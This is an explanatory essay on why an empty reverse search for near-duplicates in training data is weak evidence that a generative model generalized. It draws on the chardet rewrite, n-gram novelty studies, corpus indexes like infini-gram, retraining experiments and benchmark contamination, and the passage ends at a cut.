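# What the absence of near-duplicates does and does not show about generalization

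## The argument from "no match found" to "the model generalized"

A generative AI model is trained on a corpus of text, code or images. It generalizes when what it learned there lets it handle items that the corpus did not contain. Generalization is hard to tell from copying because the largest corpora run to trillions of words, too many for anyone to read. A common shortcut is reverse search, which means looking for the source of an impressive output, in the corpus if it is open and otherwise on the web. If nothing close turns up, people usually conclude that the model generalized.

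Version 7 of chardet, a Python library that guesses which character encoding a file uses, came out on March 2, 2026. Its release notes credit the rewrite to "Dan Blanchard via Claude". Blanchard has maintained the library for over 12 years, and he used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for the rewrite. The old code's license also applies to works derived from it, while the new version has a permissive license, so people asked whether Claude's code was independent of the old code. In *chardet rewrite controversy*, Blanchard compared successive versions with JPlag, a plagiarism detector that ignores formatting and variable names. Version 7 had an average similarity of 0.04% to version 6 and a maximum of 1.30%, while most pairs of older versions scored between 81% and 99%. Only 47 tokens (the small units into which JPlag divides code) matched, and they came from import statements, command-line boilerplate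 and a false match on some comma-separated values. Blanchard concluded that the new library is not a derivative work.

That legal conclusion is narrower than "the model generalized", but it rests on the same kind of evidence. Blanchard also acknowledges that Claude's training data included the old chardet source. When he asked Claude to describe the old library from memory, it explained the state machines and the frequency analysis in detail, though it got the class hierarchy and a confidence formula wrong. Claude therefore knew a good deal about the code it was replacing, and JPlag's near-zero overlap score cannot show whether the new program draws on that knowledge.

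The practice predates AI coding assistants. Papers on image generators commonly show samples beside their nearest neighbours, the closest training images by some measure. *On Memorization in Probabilistic Deep Generative Models* (van den Burg and Williams, 2021) describes and criticises this habit. Reports on language models commonly measure how much text test items share with the training data. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) follows this convention and labels a test item clean if fewer than 20% of its 50-character substrings occur in the corpus.

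### Exact, near and semantic duplicates

What counts as a match depends on the kind of duplicate. An exact duplicate repeats the whole test item word for word, apart from formatting. A near-duplicate differs by small changes, under some stated measure of similarity. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026), which presents a search tool for very large corpora, gives the example of "Alice has 8 pens" and "Alice has 5 pens". An exact search for the first sentence would miss the second.

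A semantic duplicate has the same content or solution in different words or form. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) found a training item that is a semantic duplicate of an exercise in the MBPP benchmark, a fixed set of short Python test problems. The exercise asks for a function that flattens a nested list, which means turning lists within lists into one plain list. The benchmark's solution uses a loop and a stack, while the training item's function calls itself on each sublist. The two don't look much alike, but a model that had learned the training item would have what it needs to solve the exercise.

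### The six premises

Getting from an empty search to a claim about what a model can do takes at least six premises:

1. The search covered the training data.
2. Its measure of similarity registers a copy as a match.
3. An output without a close match does not depend on particular training items.
4. The output is right, and not by luck.
5. The output lies outside the training distribution (in formal terms, it comes from a different probability distribution than the training data did).
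6. Such an output shows capability or understanding.

Each of these can fail while the others hold. In an early example, *On End-to-End Program Generation from User Intention by Deep Neural Networks* (2015), Mou, Men and colleagues trained a small recurrent neural network (RNN) on student programs for four exercises, with more than 500 solutions to each. Given the comment "find the maximum and second maximum numbers", the network produced a program of about 280 characters. They found no identical program in the training set, and wrote that this "rules out the possibility that RNN works by exact memorizing". The argument is sound as far as it goes, because they had the whole training set and identity is easy to check. But the program had four wrong characters and needed correcting before it would work. The exercise was also one of the four used in training, so the output was about as in-distribution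 as an output can be. They also ran a clone detector, which found one training program with the same algorithm and another with much the same variable names.

Mou and colleagues knew what they were searching, an advantage that work on commercial models usually lacks. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) invented rules for fictional languages, described them to several language models without giving examples, and tested whether the models could follow them. To check that the tasks were new, they searched several public corpora for pieces of the rules and found only short fragments. For GPT-4o, one of the models tested, these corpora were a stand-in because its training corpus is closed. They were confident that the full set of tasks and answers had not been in the training data, but say they cannot guarantee this for commercial models. They also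 report that during pilot testing ChatGPT appeared to recall fragments of a rule weeks later. They regard their results as favourable and claim evidence of abstraction, but do not claim human-equivalent understanding.

Even a search that covered all the training data could fail to recognise a copy. In *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) gave code models the opening lines of functions from their training data, then ran the completions on a range of inputs to see whether they behaved like the originals. They did the same with reference models, mostly earlier checkpoints that had not yet trained on that data. One training function had values hard-coded for particular cities. The model that had trained on it wrote code with a different structure, but its results matched the original's on 80% of the inputs, while the reference model's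 code never matched. The trained model's completion scored 0.26 on a standard measure of textual overlap, below their near-verbatim threshold of 0.75. For OLMo-3-32B, an open model, the text measure missed 92% of the functions that the execution test flagged.

The city example also counts against the idea that an output without a close textual match does not depend on particular training items. Meeus and colleagues concede that their reference models are imperfect, since the target models saw other new data too and may simply have become better at programming. But general skill seems unlikely to produce one author's hard-coded values. Comparison with a reference model tests for dependence on training items, which is a different quantity from resemblance to them. Van den Burg and Williams express dependence as a leave-one-out score: the log probability that a model assigns to an item after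 training with it, minus the log probability after training without it. The score does not use distance to a nearest neighbour. A score of 10 means that including the item in the training data made it about 22,000 times as likely.

An output can match nothing in the training data and still be bad. Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, separate novelty, the lack of copies, from fidelity, how well a model's outputs fit the true data distribution. They point out that a model generating pure noise has perfect novelty and zero fidelity. For a single answer, the counterpart of fidelity is correctness, which reverse search doesn't test, so garbage passes easily. Even a correct answer can be a fluke if the question leaves few options to guess from or if someone picked the one good output out of hundreds.

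### How much a failed search should move belief

Two error rates determine what an empty result is worth. The recall of a search, r, is the share of true matches that it finds. Its false-alarm rate, f, is the share of uncopied outputs that it flags anyway. If the output was copied, the search comes back empty with probability 1 − r; if it was not, with probability 1 − f. By Bayes' rule:

odds of "not copied" after the search = odds before the search × (1 − f) / (1 − r)

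A report of "no match found" can be strong or weak evidence that an output was not copied, depending on the search's recall. As an invented example, suppose the odds start even and the false-positive rate f is 0.05. If recall is 0.95, the report multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.05 = 19, and belief that the output was not copied rises from 50% to 95%. If recall is 0.10, the report multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, and belief rises only to 51%.

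False alarms hardly matter for an empty result. In the better of the two invented searches, raising f from 0.05 to 0.20 lowers the factor only from 19 to 16, while lowering recall from 0.95 to 0.80 reduces it to 4.75. A search's recall also depends on the kind of duplicate. A string search may catch nearly every exact copy but almost no semantic duplicates. The same empty result could then justify 95% belief that nobody had written those words before, but only 51% belief that the corpus lacked the solution. Recall for semantic duplicates can be very low in practice. Spiesberger and colleagues found that no single method of decontamination (removing from training data the items that match a benchmark) caught more than 6.5% of the semantic duplicates they had confirmed.

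Meeus and colleagues report rates that can be used in the formula. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, textual measures caught 26% to 29% of the completions that behaved like the original function, and the best language-model judge caught 68%. Finding no match with the textual measures would then raise a 50% probability of generalization to about 57% or 58%, and finding none with the judge would raise it to about 76%. These figures overstate how well a real search would do, because each comparison started with the right training function, which a real search would first have to find.

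The even starting odds were also an assumption. In the Python sample on which Meeus and colleagues tested these measures, just under 2% of completions behaved like the original, so anyone who always guessed "not equivalent" would have been right about 98% of the time without searching. A high final belief can therefore come almost entirely from the starting odds rather than the search. For a model rewriting a library whose source it trained on, the starting odds of "not equivalent" would be much lower.

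Running several searches helps less than it seems to. Blanchard cites three independent measures: JPlag, a record of which lines survive from earlier versions, and a fingerprinting tool called Copydetect. Their factors multiply only if one measure missing a copy doesn't make the others more likely to miss it. All three compare text or tokens, so they could all miss old logic in a new structure. His comparison of the two architectures addresses that problem more directly. The old library ran many stateful detectors in parallel, and the new one passes the input through a 12-stage pipeline.

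When a corpus is closed, researchers often test the model instead by giving it the first part of a benchmark problem and checking whether it can complete the rest. Anand (2026), in *How Much Is Left Matters*, checked this test for false alarms and misses on seven open-weight models. Given 80% of each problem, the models completed the remainder exactly in 6.2% of cases on a 2026 mathematics contest that postdates all of them. Problems in that contest typically end in a stock request such as "Find m+n", so the remainder can sometimes be guessed without having seen the problem. These false alarms disappeared when the prompt contained 60% or less of the problem. Misses are harder to confirm. Two of the models descend from Qwen2.5-Math models, one of which can complete more than half of a well-known benchmark from memory, yet the descendants showed almost no such recall. Anand says this is consistent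 with a miss but does not prove one, and advises treating a negative result as weak evidence.

### Why a score needs a baseline

We can't tell whether JPlag's 1.30% similarity score is low without knowing what unrelated work would score. A held-out baseline provides that figure by using the same measure to compare new, human-made items with the training data.

*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) measured the longest stretch of text that each correct solution from DeepMind's programming-contest system shared with the training data, and did the same for human solutions. The model's average was slightly higher, but about 3% of human solutions shared a stretch longer than 600 characters, compared with less than 1% of the model's. Without the human figures, a shared stretch of 805 characters would look like plain copying, but 1.66% of human Python solutions contain a stock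 class of that length for fast input and output.

The older version pairs in the chardet comparison show what JPlag scores look like when code carries over, though even there the average can mislead. Version 6 averaged only 3.30% against version 5.2 because Blanchard had added a lot of training infrastructure, even though the detection code carried forward unchanged and the maximum stayed at 80%. The comparison lacks a JPlag score for two encoding detectors that different people wrote independently. Blanchard compares chardet's design with three such detectors but does not run JPlag on them, so we can't tell whether 1.30% is more or less than convention alone would produce.

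Baselines work best for groups of outputs. *LLM generation novelty through the lens of semantic similarity* (2025) describes its novelty measures as relative and distributional, and warns against using them to identify memorized content. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) build a test for single passages, but it requires matched unseen text. They gave OLMo 2 32B, whose training corpus is public, the beginnings of Wikipedia passages and checked whether its next 10 tokens were identical to the original's. The tokens matched for 7.5% of passages from the training data. For comparable passages the model had never seen, the rate was about 24% as high, so roughly a quarter of the apparent memorization was ordinary predictability.

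Cooper and colleagues set a threshold that only a chosen share of unseen passages can exceed, and count a training passage as memorized only if the model's probability of producing it exceeds that threshold. This fixes the false-alarm rate but leaves recall unknown, so they say that falling short of the threshold is no evidence against memorization. That is slightly too strong, because by the formula above an empty result is some evidence against memorization whenever r is greater than f. We can't tell how much without an estimate of r.

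## Searching a corpus or the web for copied text

The simplest reverse search looks for an output's exact words in the training data. Long outputs rarely appear there in full, so researchers split them into n-grams (runs of n consecutive words or tokens) and search for each one. A text's n-gram novelty is the share of its n-grams that do not appear in the corpus.

This share depends heavily on n. Suppose a training corpus consists of two sentences, "The committee will meet again on Tuesday" and "We met on Tuesday to discuss the budget". A model splices them and changes one word, writing "The committee will meet again on Tuesday to discuss the lighthouse". The new sentence has nine 3-grams, and the corpus contains all of them except "discuss the lighthouse", so novelty at n = 3 is 1/9, or 11%. It has five 7-grams, and the corpus contains only the one that ends at "Tuesday", so novelty at n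 = 7 is 4/5, or 80%.

Novelty rises with n because any run of words that contains an unseen n-gram is itself unseen. When a text is checked against a large corpus, almost none of its single words are new, but almost all of its 100-word runs are. A novelty figure therefore means little without its n and a comparable figure for human-written text.

### Indexing trillions of tokens

Scanning trillions of tokens for every query would take far too long. Storing a table of all n-grams with their counts is also impractical, because its size grows almost exponentially with n. Liu, Min and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Infini-gram* that the 5-gram table for a 1.4-trillion-token corpus would take up 28 terabytes.

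Their search engine, infini-gram, uses a suffix array instead. A suffix is everything from some position in a text to its end, and a suffix array lists the starting positions of all suffixes in alphabetical order. The string "aabaca" has six suffixes, which sort into a, aabaca, abaca, aca, baca, ca. Suffixes that begin with the same query are next to each other in this list. The first four begin with "a", so "a" occurs four times in the string, and only one begins with "ab". To find where such a block starts, the engine repeatedly halves the part of the list it is searching, which takes about 40 steps for a trillion tokens. Infini-gram needs 7 bytes of storage per token and counts an n-gram of any length in under 20 milliseconds on average.

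Other indexes trade storage against speed. Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024), in *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*, built one whose lookup time does not grow with the corpus, but it takes 29 bytes per token. *Infini-gram mini* needs less storage but is slower. Its compressed index is 44% the size of the text, and counting a long string in the 46 terabytes it covers can take 25 seconds.

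These tools look up a string that the user supplies. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) extEnds infini-gram to check a whole model response. It works with the OLMo models, whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes all their training data. For OLMo 2 32B Instruct, this is 4.6 trillion tokens in 3.2 billion documents, including fine-tuning data. The tool looks for maximal matching spans, which are stretches of the response that occur verbatim in the training data and would stop matching if they were any longer.

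A response of 450 tokens contains about 100,000 spans, but OLMoTrace needs only one lookup per starting position. It takes the rest of the response from that position and finds where that text would fall in the sorted list of suffixes. One of the two neighbouring entries must begin with the longest match, since no other entry can share a longer opening with the text. OLMoTrace then drops spans that lie inside longer ones, and returns its results in 4.5 seconds on average.

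OLMoTrace shows the user only the spans that are longest and rarest in wording, about one for every 20 tokens of the response. It shows up to ten documents for each span and ranks them with BM25, a standard keyword-matching score, because many matches are irrelevant. *Navigating the Ocean of LLM (Pre-)Training Data* (2025) gives the example of a model writing that Celine Dion "has been involved in philanthropy". The training data may contain those words in a document about somebody else.

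Verbatim search can also overlook a source that is in the index. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables and functions. Every new name breaks a match in two. Snippets of 7 tokens seldom contain a renamed item, and on these OLMoTrace did better than a competing method. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, it scored 30 to 45 percentage points lower than that method on mean reciprocal rank, which is highest when the true source always comes first. The fragments that still matched were short and common to many documents, so the true source ranked lower.

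### Comparing models with people

In *How much do language models copy from their training data?*, McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues (2021) measured n-gram novelty with a set of analyses called RAVEN. They gave four kinds of model the openings of test documents and compared each continuation with what the human author wrote next. Three were trained on 103 million words of Wikipedia, and the fourth, OpenAI's GPT-2, on 7.7 billion words of web pages.

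In the Wikipedia models' text, 2% to 3% of the 2-grams were novel, compared with 6% in the human text. For 3-grams, the shares were 17% to 22% in the models' text and 31% in the human text. For n above 6, the models' text had a larger share of novel n-grams than the human text. GPT-2 also coined words, such as "IKEA-ness". McCoy and colleagues concluded that the models combine familiar parts in new ways rather than simply memorizing.

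The models sometimes copied long passages, which these averages obscure. GPT-2 occasionally reproduced passages of over 1,000 words from its training set. The Wikipedia corpus contains 159 formulaic articles about different years of the Boat Race, a rowing competition. All three models trained on that corpus produced the same 100-word sequence, which occurs 56 times in the corpus.

Merrill and colleagues repeated the comparison on a much larger scale with Pythia, a family of open models trained on the Pile, a corpus of 334 billion tokens. In contrast to RAVEN's results, Pythia's 2-grams were more novel than those in human text, and its n-grams were less novel for n above 4. At n = 10, 93% of Pythia's n-grams were new, compared with 98% in human text.

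| | RAVEN (2021) | Rusty-DAWG (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Largest training corpus | 7.7 billion words | 334 billion tokens |
| Next word drawn from | the 40 likeliest | all words |
| Human baseline | test text from the same source as the training data | Reddit posts and scientific papers newer than the training data |
| Novel 2-grams, model and human | 2–3% and 6% (Wikipedia models) | 8% and 5% |
| Long n-grams | model more novel | model less novel |

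The baseline probably explains much of the reversal for long n-grams. Merrill and colleagues also tried a baseline like RAVEN's, using held-out text from the Pile, and Pythia's text too was more novel than this human-written text at every n. But the held-out text was contaminated. They cut its documents to 1,000 tokens, and 2.4% of these occurred in full in the training set, while a quarter shared a run of 50 tokens with it. Web corpora contain repeated text, so randomly setting aside part of one for testing leaves copies in both parts. Using text newer than the corpus avoids that problem.

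How the models chose words cannot explain the reversal, because that would have the opposite effect. Restricting a model to likely words, as RAVEN did, makes it repeat its training data more. When Merrill and colleagues lowered Pythia's temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks unlikely words, to 0.5, the share of novel 10-grams fell from 93% to 71%. With a search procedure that favours the most probable text overall, Pythia produced a document with 408 consecutive tokens from the training data. Word choice may well explain the difference in 2-grams, though, since a model that draws from all words will occasionally produce an unlikely pair. Merrill and colleagues suggest the scale of the models and data as an explanation for the reversal.

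Their newer baseline has a weakness too. Many of the long runs that Pythia copied were software licences and stock code, and one stretch of the Apache License occurs 45,000 times in the Pile. The baseline's Reddit posts and scientific papers contain little of either, so part of the five-point gap at n = 10 may come from the kinds of document Pythia was generating.

Larger Pythia models produced less novel text than smaller ones. *LLM generation novelty through the lens of semantic similarity* found the same when comparing meaning instead of wording. This does not mean that smaller models generalize better, because mistakes also count as novel. Merrill and colleagues note that "n-gram n-gram n-gram n-gram" is a novel 4-gram relative to Dolma, a corpus of about three trillion tokens.

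More recent work therefore measures quality alongside novelty. *Beyond Memorization* (Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either is low. The researchers had models finish stories, write lines of poetry and solve practical problems with everyday objects, and GPT-4o graded the results. Models without fine-tuning scored below the human-written references, mainly because their quality was lower. On the practical problems, 52% of OLMo-7B's 5-grams were unseen, not far below the references' 60%, but its quality score was 0.46 compared with 0.91. Raising the temperature kept increasing the share of unseen n-grams, but eventually the loss of quality outweighed the gain in novelty.

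In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked 26 professional writers to judge expressions in fiction by people and by models. An expression counted as creative if it was original, made sense and suited its context. Expressions with higher n-gram novelty were more likely to be judged creative, but about 91% of judgments on the most novel quarter were still "not creative". The writers also found creativity in plain wording, such as "knowing that he wouldn't" at the right point in a story. In text from the OLMo models, but not in human text, more novel expressions were less likely to suit their context, so an unmatched phrase from these models is partly a sign of error.

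### When the training data is closed

All of these comparisons used models with known training data. infini-gram's *API Endpoint* lists complete training sets for only three fine-tuned models, all from the OLMo family. The leading commercial models have closed training data, so a search has to use the web or an open corpus instead.

In *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024) searched for copied text in a 10-terabyte snapshot of the public web that ends in March 2022. They gave GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama models ordinary requests, such as writing a tutorial or a satire. Depending on the model, 7% to 15% of the output was in strings of at least 50 characters that appear word for word in the snapshot. Explanatory writing overlapped at least three times as much as creative writing.

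Human text on comparable tasks had a median overlap of zero, but human-written film reviews averaged over 7%. Aerni and colleagues trace this to plagiarism by some IMDb users.

Some of the models' overlap was not copied from a particular source either. Aerni and colleagues asked for news articles about events from before and after the models' training data ends, and the overlap was almost twice as high for the earlier events. The models cannot have memorized coverage of the later events, so stock phrases and older news stories would produce roughly half of the overlap in the articles on earlier events even without such memorization.

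The web only partly overlaps with a model's training data. Training data can include licensed books, private documents, pages that have since disappeared and synthetic text that another model wrote. A web search can't find any of these, which lowers its recall. The web also has pages that the developer filtered out or that are newer than the model, and a newer page may quote the model's own output. Matches to such pages are false alarms. Liu, Blanton and colleagues note that search engines may also drop results for efficiency or profit, and that Google's live index is not the same as the training data of Gemini, Google's model.

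Aerni and colleagues treat their figures as a lower bound on how much the models reproduce, which is enough for their purpose of showing that reproduction happens. Someone who argues from an empty search needs an upper bound, and searching the web does not provide one. For closed models, the premise that the search covered the training data is unverified.

Missing data limits recall, however good the search is. Suppose the searchable text holds 60% of the sources that a model might have copied. A flawless string search then has a recall of at most 0.60. With a false-alarm rate of 0.05, an empty result multiplies the odds of "not copied" by 0.95/0.40, or about 2.4, which raises a probability of 50% to about 70%. The 60% is invented, and outsiders have no good way to estimate the real figure.

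Larger indexes cover somewhat more of the text a model may have trained on. Infini-gram mini includes three monthly crawls from Common Crawl, a public web archive that supplies text for most pretraining datasets. The whole archive holds about a petabyte of text. According to *Navigating the Ocean of LLM (Pre-)Training Data*, an ordinary suffix array for it would cost $560,000 a month to store, but a compressed index is feasible. Even an index of the whole archive would lack licensed, private and synthetic training data.

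The choice of reference corpus may reverse a finding. *AI as Humanity's Salieri* (2024) measures novelty against web text. Padmakumar and colleagues cite its result that fine-tuning on human feedback makes models less novel, but they found the opposite when they measured against the actual training data. Fine-tuning raised the share of unseen 5-grams in OLMo-7B's lines of poetry from 41% to 71%. They suggest that the different corpora could explain the disagreement, though they tested only one pair of models.

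### Deleting the text and retraining

Researchers with full access to the training data can determine whether it contains a string, but a model may be able to produce the string whether or not it is there. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* by deleting text from a corpus and training new models without it.

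Liu and colleagues trained models of four sizes, up to 2.8 billion parameters, on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages. They then gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document and checked whether it continued with exactly the next 25. The 1.6-billion-parameter model did so for 151,598 sequences. They deleted these sequences from the corpus, trained a new model from scratch on what remained and repeated the test.

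They repeated this with filters of different strictness. The exact filter deletes a passage only if all 50 tokens match. The strictest one deletes any 50-token window that shares even a single run of five tokens with any of the sequences. For the 1.6-billion-parameter model the results were:

| A passage is deleted if it shares | Share of corpus kept | Deleted sequences still completed |
|---|---|---|
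| all 50 tokens | 99.95% | 40% |
| a run of 20 tokens | 99.4% | 8% |
| a run of 10 tokens | 98.4% | 2.6% |
| a run of 5 tokens | 69% | 1.1% |

The other sizes gave similar figures, from 40% to 48% under the exact filter and from 1.0% to 1.8% under the strictest. These figures include only perfect completions. If up to 10 tokens may differ, the 1.6-billion-parameter model's share under the exact filter rises from 40% to 61%.

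Near-duplicates account for many of the survivors. One deleted sequence was an advertisement for a custom essay on "Looking At The Chinese Lifestyle And Norms". The corpus still contained the same advertisement for other essay titles, so the new model only had to copy the title from the prompt into the template. Another was the Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution, which remained in the corpus with slightly different punctuation and capitalization. Liu and colleagues randomly chose six survivors, two from each of the three weaker filters, and searched for training passages within 20 token edits of each. They found near-duplicates for all six.

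A filter can also miss shared text when the overlaps are short. A word-game site uses the same sentences for every word it lists, changing only the word and its letters. The 20-token filter kept the site's entry for "amp" because the text it shares with the entries for other words comes in runs of fewer than 20 tokens.

Most of the sequences that remain under the strictest filter are predictable patterns. The model continued alphabets, numbered lists and the ten times table, from "10 x 3 =" to "10 x 7 = 70". Liu and colleagues checked whether GPT-2 XL, a model of similar size trained on other data, could also complete the remaining sequences. GPT-2 XL completed a larger share of them as the filter got stricter, as one would expect if those sequences are predictable rather than remembered.

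A few of the surviving sequences are neither templates nor patterns. One is a list of the first US presidents with their terms of office. The dates don't follow a rule, and the filter had removed every passage that shared five consecutive tokens with the list. The model presumably learned the dates from pages that present them in another form. Finding those pages would require a search by meaning.

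Liu and colleagues found no survivor that they would call creative generalization, but their sample could hardly have contained one. It included only text that the first model could already reproduce, which tends to be boilerplate or famous passages. For the same reason, the 40% figure is not an estimate of how often an ordinary unmatched output depends on a close source. The models were also small by current standards. In a second experiment, they showed that fine-tuning data can lead a model to reproduce a chosen text even when the data shares no n-grams of a given length with that text.

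The retrained models show that a model's output can depend on a source even when a search finds no overlap. A search of the filtered corpus for the essay advertisement's exact words would find nothing, although the model was reciting a template from that corpus. A stricter search finds more such cases but also flags much unrelated text. The five-token filter had to discard 31% of the corpus to bring the survivors down to 1%.

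A verbatim match can arise without copying. The ten times table was in the original corpus, so a search there would have found an apparent source for the model's line, but the model retrained without the table produced the same line. OLMoTrace finds a similar match in a correct OLMo answer to a problem from the AIME, an American mathematics contest. One step calculates that there are 210 ways to choose 4 things from 10. The same line occurs in the fine-tuning data, but many people solving the problem would write it too.

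## Matches in meaning, and what they do to benchmark scores

Tracing the retrained model's list of US presidents to its source requires a search by meaning, which usually relies on embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a text, so that texts with similar content get similar lists. To measure how close two embeddings are, we usually treat them as arrows and take the cosine of the angle between them, which is called cosine similarity. It is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

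### Novelty as distance in meaning

In *LLM generation novelty through the lens of semantic similarity*, Davydov and colleagues define the semantic novelty of an output y as the smallest cosine distance between its embedding and that of any document d in the training corpus:

semantic novelty of y = minimum over all d of [1 − cos(φ(y), φ(d))]

Here φ turns a text into its embedding. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this invented example uses two. Suppose the output sits at (3, 4) and the corpus consists of two documents at (4, 3) and (−4, 3). The cosine similarities are 0.96 and 0. Semantic novelty depends only on the closest document, so it is 1 − 0.96 = 0.04.

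Davydov and colleagues measured this for SmolLM and SmolLM2, two families of small language models with public pretraining data. They worked in three stages:

1. Retrieve. They cut the corpus into passages of 512 tokens and used embeddings to fetch the 100 passages closest to each output.
2. Rerank. One embedding per passage is coarse, so they split outputs and passages into chunks of 50 to 500 tokens. A slower model that compares texts token by token then scored each chunk of output against the candidates, and they kept the highest score.
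3. Calibrate. They ran human-written text from outside the corpus through the same steps and divided the models' scores by the human median.

A calibrated score of 1 means that a model's text is as close to the training data as human text is, and a higher score means that the model's text is less novel. The third stage is a held-out baseline, which is needed because raw scores vary with length and subject.

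When given the first 1,000 tokens of human documents to continue, SmolLM scored about 1 and SmolLM2 slightly higher. Without a prompt, both models produced text closer to their training data. The resemblance extended over hundreds of tokens, much further than word-for-word matching had suggested. But resemblance in meaning is weaker evidence of reuse than a long verbatim match, because two texts on the same subject will have similar embeddings even if neither writer has read the other.

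Nonsense scores as novel, as it does with n-grams, so Davydov and colleagues compared tasks using only outputs that passed a check for correctness. Correct answers to school mathematics problems were closer to the training data than correct answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Fine-tuning on instructions generally made the answers more novel. The weakest models had few answers that passed the check, and one had only 15 correct mathematics answers.

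It is also imperfect. When asked what happens if you swallow gum, a SmolLM2 model without instruction tuning answered that "swallowing gum is not harmful", which scored 4.88. The instruction-tuned version warned of a blockage in the digestive system, which scored 0.51, making it far more novel. The reference answer states that gum passes through the digestive system, so the more novel answer fits it less well, yet both counted as correct.

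### Looking for the source of an idea

Human experts should be better than embeddings at recognising a known method under new names, but whether they do depends on their task. In a 2024 study by Si and colleagues, experts rated research proposals by people and by a language model, and judged the model's proposals more novel. *All That Glitters is Not Novel* (Gupta and Pruthi, 2025) instead asked 13 experts to presume plagiarism and search for the sources.

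The experts examined 50 AI-written research documents: 36 new proposals from Si and colleagues' software, 4 proposals that Si and colleagues had published as examples, and 10 papers by a system called The AI Scientist. A score of 5 meant that the method matched one or two earlier papers part by part, and a 4 meant that much of it came from two or three earlier papers without credit. Gupta and Pruthi then asked the researchers who wrote the supposed sources to confirm the overlap. Counting only confirmed cases, 14% of the documents scored 5 and another 10% scored 4, for a total of 24%. The total was 36% when cases where Gupta and Pruthi could not reach those researchers were included.

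One published example is a proposal to measure a model's uncertainty with a "resonance graph". An expert matched the proposal step by step to a 2023 paper that calls the same thing a weighted adjacency matrix, and that paper's authors agreed with the match. Reviewers in the original study had not noticed it.

Experts asked to look for a proposal's source find more of the earlier work than experts asked only to rate its novelty, because they take the method apart and search for each piece. Experts rating novelty compare the proposal with whatever they remember, and new terminology is enough to keep them from recalling the old paper. Experts who rate a proposal as novel may therefore do so only because they didn't search for its source.

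The instruction may also raise the false-alarm rate. Gupta and Pruthi acknowledge that it invites confirmation bias, and in four cases the source authors lowered the expert's score by two points or more. The 24% already includes those corrections. But the experts did not examine any human-written proposals under the same instruction, so we don't know how often they would have found borrowing in those. We also don't know whether the borrowed methods came from the training data. The software that wrote most of the proposals first retrieves related papers and gives them to the model, so some sources may have been in the prompt.

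Automated checks did worse than the experts. The proposal software has its own plagiarism filter, which searches an academic database and uses a language model to compare the results with the proposal. It discards only about 1% of proposals, and the proposals that experts scored 5 had passed it. To measure recall, Gupta and Pruthi used GPT-4o to disguise 480 published papers as new proposals. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each identified about 89% of the copies when given the proposal and its source side by side. When they had to find the source through the database, GPT-4o caught 68.5% and Claude 51.3%. The plagiarism service Turnitin and the literature-search system OpenScholar caught none in a sample of 36.

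The difference between 89% and 68.5% shows that finding the source is harder than recognising it. Every proposal in the test was a copy, so the false-alarm rate is unknown. If we assume it is 0.05, an empty result from GPT-4o with database search multiplies the odds of "not copied" by 0.95/0.315, or about 3. That would raise a 50% probability to 75%. An empty result from Turnitin would not raise it.

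Source search works better when the searcher knows which corpus holds the sources. *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2026* (Greiner-Petter, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which language models merged two to four scientific papers into a new one, and entrants had to find the originals among 100,000 articles. The best system, which combined embeddings with the keyword score BM25 and searched for one sentence at a time, ranked 85% of the sources in its top 10 and 96% in its top 100. Searching by meaning can't replace searching by words. BM25 alone put 58% of the sources in the top 10, compared with 45% for one embedding model alone, probably because technical terms survive paraphrasing.

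These figures are close to a best case because the organisers kept only generated papers that retained recoverable traces of their sources, and every source was in the collection. The competition also did not test the next step, which is deciding whether any of the 100 ranked candidates is a true match.

### Benchmark problems in the training data

A benchmark score is supposed to show how well a model handles problems it has not seen, so the relevant search looks for semantic duplicates of the test items in the training data. Spiesberger and colleagues ran the largest such search so far, on the training data of Olmo 3, a later model in the OLMo family. They covered all of the post-training data and a 1% sample of the pretraining data, about 260 gigabytes of text.

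For each test problem, the study computed the cosine similarity to every text in the training sample. It took 100 candidates per dataset from the closest 0.1%, and a language model judged whether each was a semantic duplicate. A training item counted as a duplicate if it posed the same task or a more general one, or if it supplied the key insight. A stronger model then rechecked the accepted pairs.

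They found duplicates for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 75.9% of problems from CodeForces, a programming contest site. Easier CodeForces problems were more likely to have one. When they checked only the closest text to each problem, they found duplicates for 28.4% of CodeForces problems, missing 63% of those with a known duplicate.

The shares could be too high, because a problem counts if even one of its many candidates passes, so rare errors by the judge would add up. In a sample that Spiesberger and colleagues labelled by hand, the first judge wrongly accepted at most 5.5% of the non-duplicates in any category. Wrongly accepted candidates can't explain the MBPP result, since 40% of the candidates passed. The shares could also be too low, because the first judge missed 30% of the CodeForces pairs in which the training problem was the more general one, and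 the researchers never searched 99% of the pretraining data. Given the definition of a duplicate, the figures are more likely too low than too high.

The definition is broad, however. In one MBPP exercise, the task is to find the largest difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any stretch of a binary string. In its "duplicate", the task is to find the stretch of a list of integers with the largest sum. A solution to the second also solves the first if each 0 counts as +1 and each 1 as −1, but a programmer has to notice this connection. In 63% of the CodeForces pairs and 43% of the MBPP pairs, the two problem statements differed and only the algorithm was the same.

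Other MBPP exercises involve finding the even numbers in a list or computing the volume of a sphere. Any large collection of programming lessons will contain these problems, even if nobody leaked the test. A 100% duplicate rate undermines the claim that MBPP measures performance on unfamiliar problems, though not the claim that a model can write common functions.

### What standard filters remove

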